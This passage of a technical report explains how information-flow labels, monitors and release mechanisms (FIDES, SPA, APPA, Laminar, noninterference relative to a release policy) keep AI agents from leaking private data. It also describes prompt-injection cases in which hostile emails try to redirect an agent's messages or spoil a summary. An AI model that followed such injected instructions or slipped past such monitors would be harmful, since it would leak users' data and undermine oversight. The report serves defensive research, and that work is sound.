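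A booking can also depend on private data in this way. If Ruth asks her assistant to book an appointment with the specialist her doctor's letter recommends, the letter determines which clinic the assistant contacts. The clinic learns that she needs its kind of treatment, and a card company that sees whom she paid might learn this too. The assistant doesn't need to send either of them the rest of the letter.

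### Whether to act at all

An assistant told to "email the auditor if any invoice looks wrong" can reveal private data even if the email always says the same thing, because whether it sends the email has to depend on the invoices. When no email arrives, the auditor can infer that the invoices look fine. Ruth creates the same kind of flow if she tells her assistant to answer a supplier only if its price is the lowest. After a week of silence, the supplier can guess that its price wasn't the lowest.

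An action can depend on private data without revealing anything new to the people who see it. Costa and colleagues discuss a banking task in which the agent changes the user's password if a recent transaction looks suspicious. The change depends on the transactions, but the bank already has those. If the agent checked the transactions against the user's private diary, the bank might learn something about the diary.

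A refusal reveals information if it occurs only in some private states. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) considers an assistant that tells someone it has records they may not see, which reveals that the records exist. The paper's remedy is to give the same answer when there are no records. US government agencies try something similar when they neither confirm nor deny that they have a document, which works only if they also give that response when they don't have one.

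A uniform answer suits a caller who has no right to know, but a patient who asks whether tomorrow's appointment is still on needs a yes or a no. If the patient may see their own booking, answering them is not a flow to an outsider. But if a neighbour calls and the user wants the assistant to answer, the answer does flow to an outsider.

### Alex, Priya and Marco

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published in June 2026, shows how a small difference in who received one email can determine whether an agent may answer another. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious but not yet entitled to see the figures. The agent reads both emails before replying to Marco, so even without an attack, its reply may reveal Priya's figures.

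Priya's email has the permitted readers Alex and Priya, and Marco's has Alex and Marco. The reply gets the intersection of the two sets:

$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

Marco is not in the resulting set, so the agent must not send him the reply on its own authority.

Now suppose Priya had copied Marco on her email. The calculation becomes

$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya},\text{Marco}\} \cap \{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}.$$

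Marco is allowed to read the reply, and the agent can send it without asking Alex. Even a reply with all the sales figures would tell Marco only what he was entitled to know.

Priya is missing from both results because Marco wrote only to Alex. So once the agent has read Marco's email, this rule also stops it from replying to Priya, even to thank her for the figures. Copying Marco on the first email doesn't change that.

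Whether a task requires a flow depends on what the reply has to contain, but the labels record what the agent has read. If Marco asks how sales went and Alex wants him to have the number, the reply must vary with Priya's figures. If Alex wants him to wait, "the figures come out next week" is correct whatever the figures are. A reply about lunch doesn't depend on them either. The label is {Alex} in all three cases, so the agent may not send any of these replies.

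### Tasks on the other side of the line

A task needs no such flow if everyone who sees the result is already allowed to read the data behind it, as when an assistant summarizes Ruth's own emails for her. Kravchenko and colleagues check replies to the user like messages to any other recipient, which matters when an assistant has access to files that the user isn't allowed to open. For example, a summary of personnel records would be a leak if the assistant showed it to a new colleague who isn't allowed to read them.

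Writing to a private store is also safe as long as the store stays private. If the assistant saves its summary of Project X in a folder that only Ruth can open, nobody else sees any difference. If she later shares the folder, the people she shares it with can read the summary.

Microsoft's system lets a coding agent work without interruption as long as it uses only private repositories or only public ones, but it blocks a public comment after the agent has read both private code and untrusted text. However, the label "private" does not distinguish between two private repositories with different members, so details copied from one to the other could reach people who have no access to the first.

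The remaining case is writing to someone who is already allowed to read the data, which requires knowing who is allowed. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, but note that people may have shared it more widely. A label can therefore mark a flow as forbidden even when the person receiving the data has already read the email. The membership of a group chat can also change. Microsoft's sample rule for posting to a Teams channel looks up the channel's current members and compares them with the permitted readers. A post that would have been harmless yesterday can disclose data today if even one new member isn't a permitted reader.

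Small changes to a request have the same effect:

- "Send my manager a summary" needs a flow if the manager has no right to the emails. "Draft a summary for my manager" does not, because the draft stays with Ruth. If she then sends it, she releases the information herself.
- "Order this for delivery" requires an address. "Order this for collection" may not.
- "Send Karl the agenda if the budget has gone through" tells Karl about the budget. "Send Karl the agenda" does not, if the agenda itself is public.
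- "Invite everyone on the project" needs no private data if the list of members is public. "Invite everyone who got a good review" reveals something about the reviews to anyone who sees the guest list.

The table applies the test to the main cases. In each case, unless noted otherwise, the people who see the public action are not allowed to read the private input.

| Task | Private input | Public action | What must vary with the input | What need not | Carrier |
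|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer Karl an hour | Ruth's calendar | Reply to Karl | The hour | Her reasons for being busy | Selection |
| Accept or decline a supplier's price | Budget and rival offers | Reply to the supplier | The decision | Rivals' names and prices | Content |
| Pass an email to the colleague it concerns | The email | Message to one colleague | Who receives it | The text | Recipient |
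| Summarize Project X for a manager | Ruth's mailbox | Message to the manager | News about the project | Everything else in the mailbox | Content |
| Email a debugging report | Application files and logs | Email to a teammate | The description of the fault | Passwords and keys | Content |
| Look up a company named in a private file | The file | Web search | The company's name | The rest of the file | Content |
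| Fill in a delivery form | User profile | Submitted form | The address | Age, income and occupation | Content |
| Register through one's own organization, with no general option | Membership record | Choice on a website | The organization | The user's role in it | Selection |
| Register, with a general option | Membership record | Choice on a website | Nothing | The whole record | None needed |
| Alert an auditor only if an invoice looks wrong | Invoices | Email or silence | Whether the email goes out | Its wording | Whether to act |
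| Decline every question about records | The records | Refusal | Nothing | Whether any records exist | None needed |
| Send Marco the sales figures after Priya copied him | None, as far as Marco is concerned | Reply to Marco | Nothing private to him | Not applicable | None needed |
| Summarize Ruth's emails for Ruth, or save the summary in her private folder | Ruth's mailbox | None that outsiders can see | Nothing | The whole mailbox | None needed |

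## Which blocked tasks can better tracking rescue?

The labels stop Alex's agent from sending Marco either the sales figures or a reply about lunch. Better tracking can rescue the lunch reply but not the sales figures, because sending those is a flow-requiring task. Most ways to rescue a blocked task keep private data away from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

### How labels pile up

The problem is much older than language models. In 1969 Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described a computer for classified government and military work that people with different clearances could use at the same time. Every file had one of four levels, from unclassified to top secret, and could belong to any of up to 16 special compartments. The system kept a running record for each job, which was roughly one user's session. If the $e$-th file that a job opened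 had level $a_e$ and compartments $c_e$, the record became

$$A_e = \max(A_{e-1}, a_e), \qquad C_e = C_{e-1} \cup c_e.$$

Any new file the job created received the current level and compartments. Weissman called the record the high-water mark, after the ring water leaves in a bathtub.

If an officer read a secret report and then typed a shopping list, the list became secret. This happened even if the officer started the list before opening the report but left it open, because the system applied the mark again when a new file was closed. Weissman defended the rule by arguing that people make most new files from existing ones, but conceded that it "tends to overclassify" files that a job creates late. Users could lower their job's clearance during a session, but never below the mark, which returned to its lowest level when they started a new job.

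An agent's conversation history accumulates labels in the same way, and an agent with a permanent memory never gets the fresh start. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of such agents without running a language model. Each task was a random network of tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label. An agent that picked up the label kept it permanently and passed it on with its data. The simulation measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

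With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout, which directly linked agents that needed each other's data. Adding agents or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them lowered the share. But in the best-connected layouts, the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents, and even the ideal layout did not stop the labels from spreading. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design is not enough without deliberate release.

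That conclusion holds for their model, which has no way to hide data from an agent or to drop a label that turns out not to matter. The simulation also counts labels without checking what any message has to contain, so its losses include both impossible tasks and tasks that a more precise tracker would allow. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that cautious labelling can make agents unusable without safe rules for release, but it notes that hiding data in variables reduces excess labelling.

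### Sending before reading

A call's label covers only what the model has read so far, so the order of steps matters. If Alex's agent opens Priya's email and thanks her before opening Marco's, the check allows the message because she is still a permitted reader. If the agent has already opened Marco's email, the same message fails the check.

The agent can't send both replies in a single run, whatever order it works in, because opening the second email leaves only Alex in the set. It can send both if it uses two separate runs. In one, it reads only Priya's email and thanks her, and in the other, it reads only Marco's and answers him about lunch. Gregory and colleagues say extra agents helped in their simulation because of this kind of isolation.

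An agent can also do its public lookups before it opens anything private, as long as the user's request already determines what to look up.

In *SPA*, a model writes a complete plan from the user's request before any tool runs, using a small language with branches and loops. A checker then follows the labels through the plan, including its branch conditions, and rejects the plan if private data could reach someone who isn't allowed to have it. If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it exactly as written, and the model that wrote it never sees a tool result.

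Fixing the plan early stops private data from changing the plan, but not from travelling through it.

### Finer labels

Suppose Ruth's colleagues, including Karl, may see which hours she is busy, but only she may see what her appointments are. If the calendar tool puts one label on its whole result, the label has to be {Ruth}, and the assistant can't tell Karl even which hours she is busy. If each field has its own label, the busy hours can be labeled {Ruth, Karl} while the appointment titles stay {Ruth}.

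In Costa and colleagues' format, a tool result is a tree of fields, and a label can sit at any point in the tree and applies to everything below it. In their experiments, they labelled each field or list item separately, but only one level deep, so a record inside another record received a single label.

Finer labels stop helping once the model reads the titles along with the hours, because its next output inherits both labels. They therefore help most when the application also withholds the restricted fields from the model. If Karl isn't entitled to know Ruth's busy hours either, finer labels only show more exactly which field causes the problem.

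### Passing data by reference

An agent can often move data around without reading it. Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that does this with variables, which are names that stand for stored data:

1. A tool returns a result, with labels on its fields.
2. The application compares each label with the label of the conversation so far. Fields that would not make the conversation's label more restrictive stay visible.
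3. The application stores every other field in a separate memory and puts a name such as `#read_emails_0` in its place.
4. The planner writes its next tool call and uses the name wherever it wants the content to go.
5. The application replaces the name with the content and checks the call. The content keeps its own label, while the rest of the call has the label of the conversation.

Simpler designs hide every tool result. FIDES hides only what would raise the label, so the planner can still use the rest.

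Hiding the emails this way lets Alex's agent thank Priya at any point, because neither email has entered the conversation. *SPA* similarly stores results from earlier requests with their labels and shows the planner only a description of each. With its checks on, *SPA* retrieved the stored result that a later request needed in 89.9% of cases.

The planner can still learn from how the variables are arranged. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user wants to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner can't see the channel names or the messages, but it can count the variables returned. One channel returns an empty list, so the planner adds Alice there. This is harmless because the variables are meant to keep out injected instructions. But if the message counts were private, Alice would learn from the choice which channel was quietest. Under strict noninterference,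 an agent that hides private data in variables would also have to hide the number of items, or keep that number from affecting anything Alice can see.

### A quarantined model

Variables alone are not enough when a task requires understanding the text. For example, the planner can't summarize an email it hasn't read. For such tasks, FIDES follows a design by the programmer Simon Willison and uses a quarantined model, which is a second language model with no tools. The planner sends it a question and the names of some variables. The quarantined model reads the variables' contents and answers, and the application stores the answer in a new variable.

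The new variable gets the combined label of the conversation and everything the quarantined model read, so a summary of private emails is still private. The planner can pass the variable on without seeing its contents. If the planner needs the contents to decide what to do next, it can call a tool that reveals them, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

A quarantined model without tools can't look anything up. *Language-Based Agent Control* instead lets the main agent start a sub-agent that can call its own tools. The labels on what the sub-agent has read limit its later calls, and its result comes back sealed in the same way, so the main agent can't read it without raising its own label.

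### Three tasks, step by step

Costa and colleagues work through three tasks to show what these mechanisms add. Under the integrity rule they use to judge each plan, a tool call is safe if the model generated it only from trusted inputs. Emails count as untrusted because anyone can send one. An ordinary agent breaks the rule in all three tasks because it reads the emails before deciding on its next call.

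The user first wants the top three emails sent to somebody as a Slack message. With variables, two calls are enough (the names here are shortened):

```
read_emails(number=3)                          -> #emails
send_message(to=recipient, message=#emails)
```

The planner writes both calls without seeing a word of the emails, so an instruction hidden in one of them can't redirect the message.

Next, the user wants a summary of the emails sent instead. The planner passes the work of reading to the quarantined model:

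```
read_emails(number=3)                          -> #emails
query_llm("Summarize", #emails)                -> #summary
send_message(to=recipient, message=#summary)
```

A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to leave it empty. But it can't change who receives the message or make the agent call another tool.

In the third task, the agent has to look for a meeting request in the emails and create a calendar event if there is one. Now the planner has to learn something before it can continue:

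```
read_emails(number=3)                          -> #emails
query_llm("Is there a meeting request?",
          #emails, answer=yes/no)              -> #answer
inspect(#answer)
if yes:
    query_llm("Extract the details", #emails)  -> #details
    set_event(#details)
```

This plan breaks the integrity rule because the revealed answer came from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser rule that would allow the plan, since a yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

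These plans help keep attacks out, but they don't change who learns what. If the Slack recipient has no right to the emails, sending either the forwarded text or the summary still violates noninterference, even though the planner saw neither. The calendar event reveals nothing to outsiders if only Ruth can see it.

So whether the plan depends on the data and whether outsiders see something private are separate questions:

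| | No outsider has to see anything that depends on private data | An outsider has to see something that depends on private data |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool calls work whatever the data are | Save a summary of three emails in Ruth's private folder | Forward three emails unread to someone who may not read them |
| The right tool calls depend on the data | Add a requested meeting to a calendar that only Ruth can see | Accept Karl's invitation if Thursday is free, and decline it if not |

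The rows matter for prompt injection and the columns for noninterference. A monitor may block tasks in the left-hand column because labels have spread to data that doesn't need them, and better tracking can let these tasks through. Every correct way of doing a task in the right-hand column reveals something private to the outsider, so if a system reliably completes one, either its tracker missed a flow or someone chose to allow it.

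### Dropping labels that turned out not to matter

Sometimes the model has to read every document because nobody knows in advance which ones it will need. The private ones may turn out to make no difference to its output. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to drop the labels of such documents.

Applied to Marco's question about lunch, it works as follows:

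1. The model reads both emails and drafts a reply. The draft has the label {Alex}.
2. The system tests whether the model would have found the same draft almost as likely with Marco's email alone.
3. If so, the system discards the draft and runs the model again, this time with only Marco's email.
4. The new reply gets the label {Alex, Marco}, so the agent may send it.

The test uses perplexity, a number that is low when a model gives a text high probability. Let $x$ be the request, $y$ the draft, $C$ all the documents and $C_L$ the documents that the less restrictive label $L$ permits. The system accepts $L$ if

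$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C_L) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \le \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. If Marco had asked for the sales figures, the model would give the correct number a much lower probability without Priya's email. The test would normally fail and the label would stay.

The rerun makes the reply's text safe because the model that writes it sees only the permitted documents. The test is only a heuristic, and a hostile document might fool it, but a wrong result can make the answer worse without putting private content into it.

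Private data can still affect whether a reply goes out. Suppose Priya's email also mentions that she has booked lunch for the whole team. If the draft to Marco mentions her booking, it fails the test and the monitor blocks the reply. Marco would have got an answer if Priya's email had been different. Siddiqui and colleagues guarantee that the returned text depends only on permitted documents, but strict noninterference also forbids private data from affecting whether a reply is sent.

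Leaving out the comparison closes this gap. If Marco is known from the start to be the recipient, the agent can give the model only what he may read, whatever else is in the mailbox. Siddiqui and colleagues mention this shortcut for cases where the required label is known in advance. They also compare their method to secure multi-execution, which has the same drawback as the shortcut. If Marco does want the sales figures, the model has to answer him without them.

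Siddiqui and colleagues tested their method with Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. One test used 40 handwritten conversations with an agent. In 20 of them, the label could be improved because the untrusted documents were redundant or irrelevant. The method found the better label in 17 of those 20 with the small model and in 19 with the large one. Asking the model which documents had mattered worked in 9 and 16 cases. The method did less well on questions about news articles, where it improved 57% and 39% of the labels that could be improved. Both tests used integrity labels, but the method also works for confidentiality. It needs extra model calls, which are few with only two labels but in the worst case grow exponentially with the number of documents.

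*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rerun by using the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of the input feeds into each later position. It learns from labelled examples which attention patterns mean that the output used an input, and it drops the labels of the other inputs.

They also prove that a weak signal can't show that an input went unused. If an email settles a yes-or-no question and the model is almost certain of the answer, small changes to the email barely move the probabilities, so a method that measures sensitivity detects almost nothing. If a private price appears in two emails, deleting only one changes nothing, so a method that deletes one input at a time may wrongly mark both as unused. Even an input that gets very little attention can decide the output. Siddiqui and colleagues' method handles the duplicate price because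 it removes all the private documents together.

Since no such signal is proof, Xu and colleagues set the tool's threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of true flows on average, provided new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. They tested the tool on recorded steps of an agent built on the model Qwen3-8B. It removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels at a miss rate of 3.9%, while the best competing method removed 38.3%.

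This is useful progress for systems that can tolerate a small error rate, but strict noninterference allows none. Sightline keeps the original output, so when it misses a flow of private data, that output goes out with too permissive a label. The tool was also trained on judgements about whether an output visibly reflects an input, for example by copying it or basing a decision on it. By that standard, an unnoticeable change in wording doesn't count as a flow, although it would fail the two-run test.

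### What FIDES recovered on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues measured the effect of hiding data on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. They sorted the tasks by hand into those that a fixed series of calls can solve, those that also need a quarantined model, and those whose calls depend on the data. They then ran an ordinary agent and FIDES with the policy checks off and on. The table gives the task mix and the share of tasks that each agent completed using GPT-4o without attacks, averaged over five runs.

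| Setting | Fixed calls | Fixed calls and quarantined model | Data-dependent calls | Ordinary agent, checks off → on | FIDES, checks off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 75.0% → 37.0% | 63.5% → 59.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% → 73.0% | 50.0% → 41.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 98.8% → 37.5% | 65.0% → 52.5% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% | 93.3% → 20.0% | 63.8% → 47.6% |

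On the Slack tasks, the ordinary agent lost nearly four-fifths of its successes when the checks were turned on, while FIDES lost only about a quarter. FIDES had fewer successes without the checks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, for instance by confusing their names. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, averaged over the four settings.

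With the reasoning model o1, that lead grew to 16 points. On Slack with the checks on, FIDES rose to 54.3%, while the ordinary agent stayed low at 17.1% because better reasoning can't get a call past a check that depends only on labels.

Travel is the exception. Many of its tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text as long as no confidential data goes to the wrong person, and none did in these tasks. The checks therefore had little to block, and FIDES gained little from its variables to offset their drawbacks.

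Some successes were also due to luck. A simpler version of the agent, which could not look inside variables, still solved tasks that seemed to require doing so. In one task, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift. The account had only one transaction on 1 January, so the agent guessed that this was the gift and gave the right amount.

None of these figures measures how many tasks are impossible under strict noninterference. In the experiments, FIDES created variables only when a field's integrity label was more restrictive than the conversation's, never because of confidentiality. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so a task could fail the checks because the agent had read a stranger's message, even with no secret involved. Many banking tasks failed because they told the agent to read a file and follow its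 instructions, which a defence against injected instructions is supposed to prevent.

The experiments did not enforce strict noninterference either. FIDES tolerates implicit flows. Its rule for emails and Slack messages also allowed a message to go to someone not cleared to read it, if only trusted text had influenced the decision to send it. Under that rule, FIDES may forward three unread emails to an uncleared colleague. Doing so releases private data, so it does not count as a success of better tracking.

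Newer results on AgentDojo have the same limitation. Turning on information-flow checks cut *SPA*'s completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version of the benchmark in which later requests build on earlier ones. The drop again came mainly from integrity checks, which rejected plans that passed untrusted tool results to actions that require trusted ones. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that its agent and CaMeL both resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks even without policies, but this result doesn't measure whether the legitimate messages revealed private data.

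To count the impossible tasks, someone would have to decide, for each of the 97, who may read each piece of data and which results the user would accept. They would then have to check whether a single public behaviour would give an acceptable result in every case.

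## Why must the flow pass through an explicit release?

Suppose Alex does want Marco to have the sales figures. The agent has read both emails, so its label is {Alex}, and the check stops it from writing to Marco. Reading more data can't lift this restriction, because combining labels never adds a reader.

The model's output still inherits the restrictions of Priya's email even if the agent finds the same figures in a public press release. A fresh run that opened only Marco's email and the press release could answer him, but by then the figures are public, so the task no longer needs information to flow from Priya's email to Marco.

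### Three ways past a blocked message

Kravchenko and colleagues prove a formal version of this for APPA, their monitor for an agent's tool calls. Let $R$ be the agent's set of permitted readers and $P$ the recipients of a message. The monitor lets the message go only if $P \subseteq R$. Reading something with reader set $R'$ changes $R$ to $R \cap R'$, and

$$P \not\subseteq R \;\Longrightarrow\; P \not\subseteq R \cap R'.$$

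A message that fails the check now will therefore fail it after any number of further reads. The second part of the theorem goes through every other way in which APPA's state can change. Only three of them clear such a block:

- An authority rules that this one call may go ahead. The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or a second model, and the designers limit in advance what it may approve.
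- A registered program turns the private data into something less sensitive, for example by deleting personal details, and the result gets a less restrictive label.
- The data came from a tool that nobody had labelled, and a registered procedure works out who may read it. Until then, APPA treats the readers as unknown and blocks the message.

Rulings and transformations release private data, but correctly resolving an unknown label releases nothing, because the recipient was already entitled to the data. If the procedure returns a label that is too permissive, data leaks without anyone having decided to release it.

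A ruling covers the exact text and recipients of one call and doesn't change the agent's label. If Alex approves sending the sentence "Sales rose by 4%" to Marco, the agent still can't send Marco a second figure or send the same sentence to someone else.

The theorem covers only changes that APPA models. If Priya gives Marco access to her email in the mail system, that may also remove the block, but then she has released the figures herself.

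APPA also lets an agent start a child branch, a temporary copy of itself that does some of the reading and is then discarded. The parent keeps its old label unless the child returns something. A child branch can prevent a block but can't clear an existing one, because it starts with the parent's label. The child may return a value in a fixed form, such as one of three severity levels. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that fixing the form doesn't release anything by itself. The choice among three levels still carries information about what the child read, so the designers must decide explicitly who may see it.

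A tool that reads and sends in a single call could evade a monitor that checks only the agent's current label. One of APPA's test tasks includes such a tool, which reads a confidential file and emails it to an outside lawyer. APPA therefore computes the label that the call would produce and blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

### What happens without recovery

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks they designed. Each of three models attempted every task ten times. With APPA on, the models completed 88%, 89.5% and 90% of their runs, and none of the attacks built into the tasks succeeded. Unguarded versions of the same agents completed between 90% and 92.5% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 35.5%.

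In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, removing child branches from the system lowered the completion rate from 88.0% to 56.5%. The rate fell to 35.0% when refusals no longer came with a plan for getting past them. Attacks failed in both cases, so refusing alone kept the agent safe, but it left about two-thirds of the work undone.

Some Bench-Corp tasks require a flow. In one, the agent has to tell the onboarding team who Alice Chen's "buddy" is, and the name is in a confidential personnel file. If the team may not read the file, somebody has to release the name, and APPA does this with a program that removes the other personal details. Other tasks are blocked only because the labels are coarse. In one, the agent confirms that a personnel record is on file and then sends the whole company a routine update that the user has already written. The update is the same whatever the record contains, so the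 agent can complete this task by using a child branch, without releasing anything.

The percentages combine both kinds of task, so they measure the value of recovery overall, not how often a release is unavoidable. The exact differences may also be unreliable because Kravchenko and colleagues built the benchmark to exercise APPA's own mechanisms and ran the full version before the reduced ones.

### Alice and Bob's scheduler

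Ordinary programs have the same problem. *Laminar* (Roy, Porter and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that attaches labels to data in Java programs and to files and network connections in Linux. Its main example is a server that arranges a meeting between Alice and Bob, who don't run the server and don't want it to publish their calendars.

Alice's calendar carries a tag *a*. Laminar separates the right to add this tag from the right to remove it. A thread (one running strand of a program) must take on the tag before it can read the calendar, so Alice gives the server only the right to add it. Once a thread has the tag, it can't write to an ordinary file, the network or the screen. It can create a new file only if that file also carries the tag, and any other thread that reads the file is restricted in the same way. If Bob does the same for his calendar with a tag *b*, the server can work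 out when both are free but can't send the result to anyone.

To get an answer out, Alice supplies a small piece of her own code that holds both rights. The server calls this code, which reads her calendar and releases only the parts she has chosen, such as her availability between 10:00 and 1:30 on Mondays and Tuesdays. Bob supplies similar code. The server can then compare the released times and tell both of them which are possible.

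In another version of the example, a thread reads both calendars and has permission to remove Alice's tag but not Bob's. It can put the common meeting times in an output that still carries Bob's tag. If it tried to remove both tags, Laminar would stop it with an error, so Alice's permission never releases Bob's data.

This arrangement makes the server easier to check, because a reviewer can find out what Alice gives away by reading only her module. Adding Laminar to four existing applications meant changing less than 10% of their code and slowed them by 1% to 56%. But Laminar doesn't check what Alice's module releases, so if the module mistakenly published her appointment titles, the system wouldn't stop it.

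### Owners release their own data

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes how people who don't fully trust each other can each control the release of their own data. Earlier schemes left release decisions to a central authority. In this model, a label lists the data's owners and the readers each owner allows. Only people whom every owner allows may read the data.

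In the example of the two emails, a reply based on both would have the label

$$\{\text{Priya}: \text{Alex}, \text{Priya};\quad \text{Marco}: \text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\}.$$

Alex is the only person on both lists, so the result is the same as with simple reader sets. The difference is who can change the label. Any program may make a label stricter by removing readers or adding owners, but only a program that acts for Priya may add readers to her list or remove her as an owner. If she adds Marco, both lists contain Alex and Marco, and the reply can go to him. Alex can't add Marco to her list for her, even though he may read her email.

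This rule depends on who kept Marco out, which the simple label {Alex} doesn't record. Myers and Liskov therefore keep a separate list for each owner.

Their longer example is a medical study that releases data in four steps:

1. Patients let a trusted program extract records without names and pass them to the researchers, who become the new owners.
2. The researchers add the makers of a statistics package as readers, so that the package can analyse the records.
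3. The package combines the records with its makers' private database. The result belongs to both groups, and only the makers may read it. The makers remove their own restriction so that the researchers can read it too.
4. The researchers remove the last restriction and publish.

In the third step, the makers release one result and keep their database private. In the fourth, as Myers and Liskov note, publication is acceptable only if there are enough patients that nobody can infer anything about an individual. The label rules don't check this. They guarantee that the researchers made the decision, but that decision could still be wrong.

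### A named downgrader

The ownership rules govern single steps. Noninterference describes a whole system's behaviour, so it needs a version that leaves room for releases. One version comes from Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, which studies policies that let one part of a system affect another only by way of a third. In Ruth's case, such a policy would allow two flows:

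$$\text{calendar} \longrightarrow \text{release step} \longrightarrow \text{Karl}$$

Under ordinary noninterference policies, permission is transitive. If the calendar may affect the release step and the release step may affect Karl, then the calendar may affect Karl directly. Rushby drops this assumption, so a policy can let the calendar affect Karl only through the release step, which the literature calls a downgrader.

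The formal test adapts Goguen and Meseguer's, which deletes all of a group's commands, to delete only those whose effects no later command of the downgrader could have passed on. An appointment Ruth adds after the last release must not affect what Karl sees, though one she added before it is allowed to. Rushby credits this definition to Haigh and Young but argues that their theorem for proving that a system satisfies it is wrong.

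Once a release has happened, the definition does not limit how much Karl may learn about earlier appointments, so a downgrader that forwarded the whole calendar would satisfy it.

### Noninterference relative to what the policy releases

To limit the content, the policy has to name it. Let $D$ be the release function, so that $D(h)$ is whatever the policy allows outsiders to learn about the private data $h$. The requirement is

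$$D(h) = D(h') \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Obs}(x,h) = \mathrm{Obs}(x,h') \quad \text{for all } x, h, h'.$$

Two runs that agree on the public inputs and on $D$ of the private data must look the same from outside. For agents that choose partly at random, the distributions of what is visible from outside must be equal. The requirement reduces to strict noninterference when $D$ gives the same value for all private data, and it forbids nothing when $D$ returns all the private data.

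Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands use this idea in a survey of release policies, which *Report on safe information release* (Askarov, Barthe and colleagues, 2008) summarizes and reprints. In their example, a system may reveal whether a secret number is even or odd, so an outsider may see a difference between 6 and 7, but not between 6 and 8.

Let $D$ be Ruth's free or busy status for each hour on Thursday. Take three calendars with one appointment each: the dentist at 10, a recruiter at 10, and the dentist at 2. The first two have the same value of $D$, and the third has a different one. The table shows what Karl would receive from assistants that follow different rules.

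| Rule the assistant follows | Dentist at 10 | Recruiter at 10 | Dentist at 2 | Satisfies the requirement on these calendars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 10 if it is free, otherwise 2 | "2 o'clock" | "2 o'clock" | "10 o'clock" | Yes |
| Say what the appointment is | "Dentist at 10" | "Recruiter at 10" | "Dentist at 2" | No |
| Offer 10 unless a medical appointment is in the way | "2 o'clock" | "10 o'clock" | "10 o'clock" | No |

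Only the first two calendars have to produce the same reply. The last rule's replies never mention an appointment, but the rule still fails because Karl's answer depends on the kind of appointment. Strict noninterference would reject all three rules.

With this $D$, the earlier impossibility proof no longer applies to Karl's request, because the assistant may behave differently for each pattern of free hours, and a free hour it names is correct for every calendar with that pattern. If Ruth is fully booked and wants the assistant to move her least important appointment, $D$ would also have to include something about importance, since every fully booked day has the same pattern. A $D$ that contains all of Ruth's free hours also permits too much for Karl's request, because the assistant could send him all of them when he needs only one. Choosing the smallest $D$ that still works is a separate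 problem.

A release can also depend on public facts. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that reveals a secret only if a public payment exceeds a threshold. $D$ can take the public input $x$ as well as the private data to cover such cases.

Any system that satisfies strict noninterference also satisfies this requirement for every $D$, and loosening the policy to allow more information out never makes an acceptable system unacceptable. Askarov and colleagues reprint both conditions among the survey's "sanity checks" for definitions of release. Another check is that a permitted release must not hide other leaks. Here, permission to tell Karl that Ruth is busy at 10 doesn't include permission to tell him why.

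A drawback of the requirement is that it considers only which private states an outsider could in principle tell apart, however much computing that would take. Suppose the policy releases an encrypted copy of the calendar, and different calendars always give different encrypted copies. Two calendars then agree on $D$ only if they are identical, so the requirement would let the assistant send the calendar unencrypted. The survey gives similar examples with encryption and password hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords. Policies that rely on encryption therefore need a definition that accounts for what an attacker can feasibly compute.

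### What, who, where and when

A good $D$ still leaves gaps. Suppose a shop may reveal at most four digits of a customer's card number for each purchase, but nobody has specified who picks the digits. An attacker can ask for different ones each time and have all 16 after four purchases. Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by four questions to expose gaps like this one:

| Question | A possible answer for Ruth's calendar | What could go wrong without an answer |
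|---|---|---|
| What may get out? | Free or busy status | The release includes appointment titles |
| Who controls the release? | Ruth | Karl words his email so that the assistant reveals more |
| Where may it happen? | In one small release program | Any part of the agent can release data, so a reviewer must check all of it |
| When may it happen? | After Ruth has agreed to the meeting | Karl gets the times even if she doesn't want to meet |

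The systems above control different aspects of a release. Noninterference relative to $D$ limits what information may be released. Ownership labels determine who may decide to release it, although preventing untrusted text from influencing that decision also requires robust declassification. Rushby's downgrader and Alice's module determine where the release happens. APPA can also enforce conditions on when it happens. In one Bench-Corp task, the agent must log a legal clearance before it emails contract terms to a client, and in another it may send a release code only once.

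Answering one question about a release doesn't answer the others. The survey describes a program that releases the square of a secret through an ordinary assignment, while the instruction marked as the release is in a branch that never runs. The program reveals only what the policy allows, but a reviewer who inspected only the marked instruction would miss the assignment where the release happens.

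### The rival course: let implicit flows through

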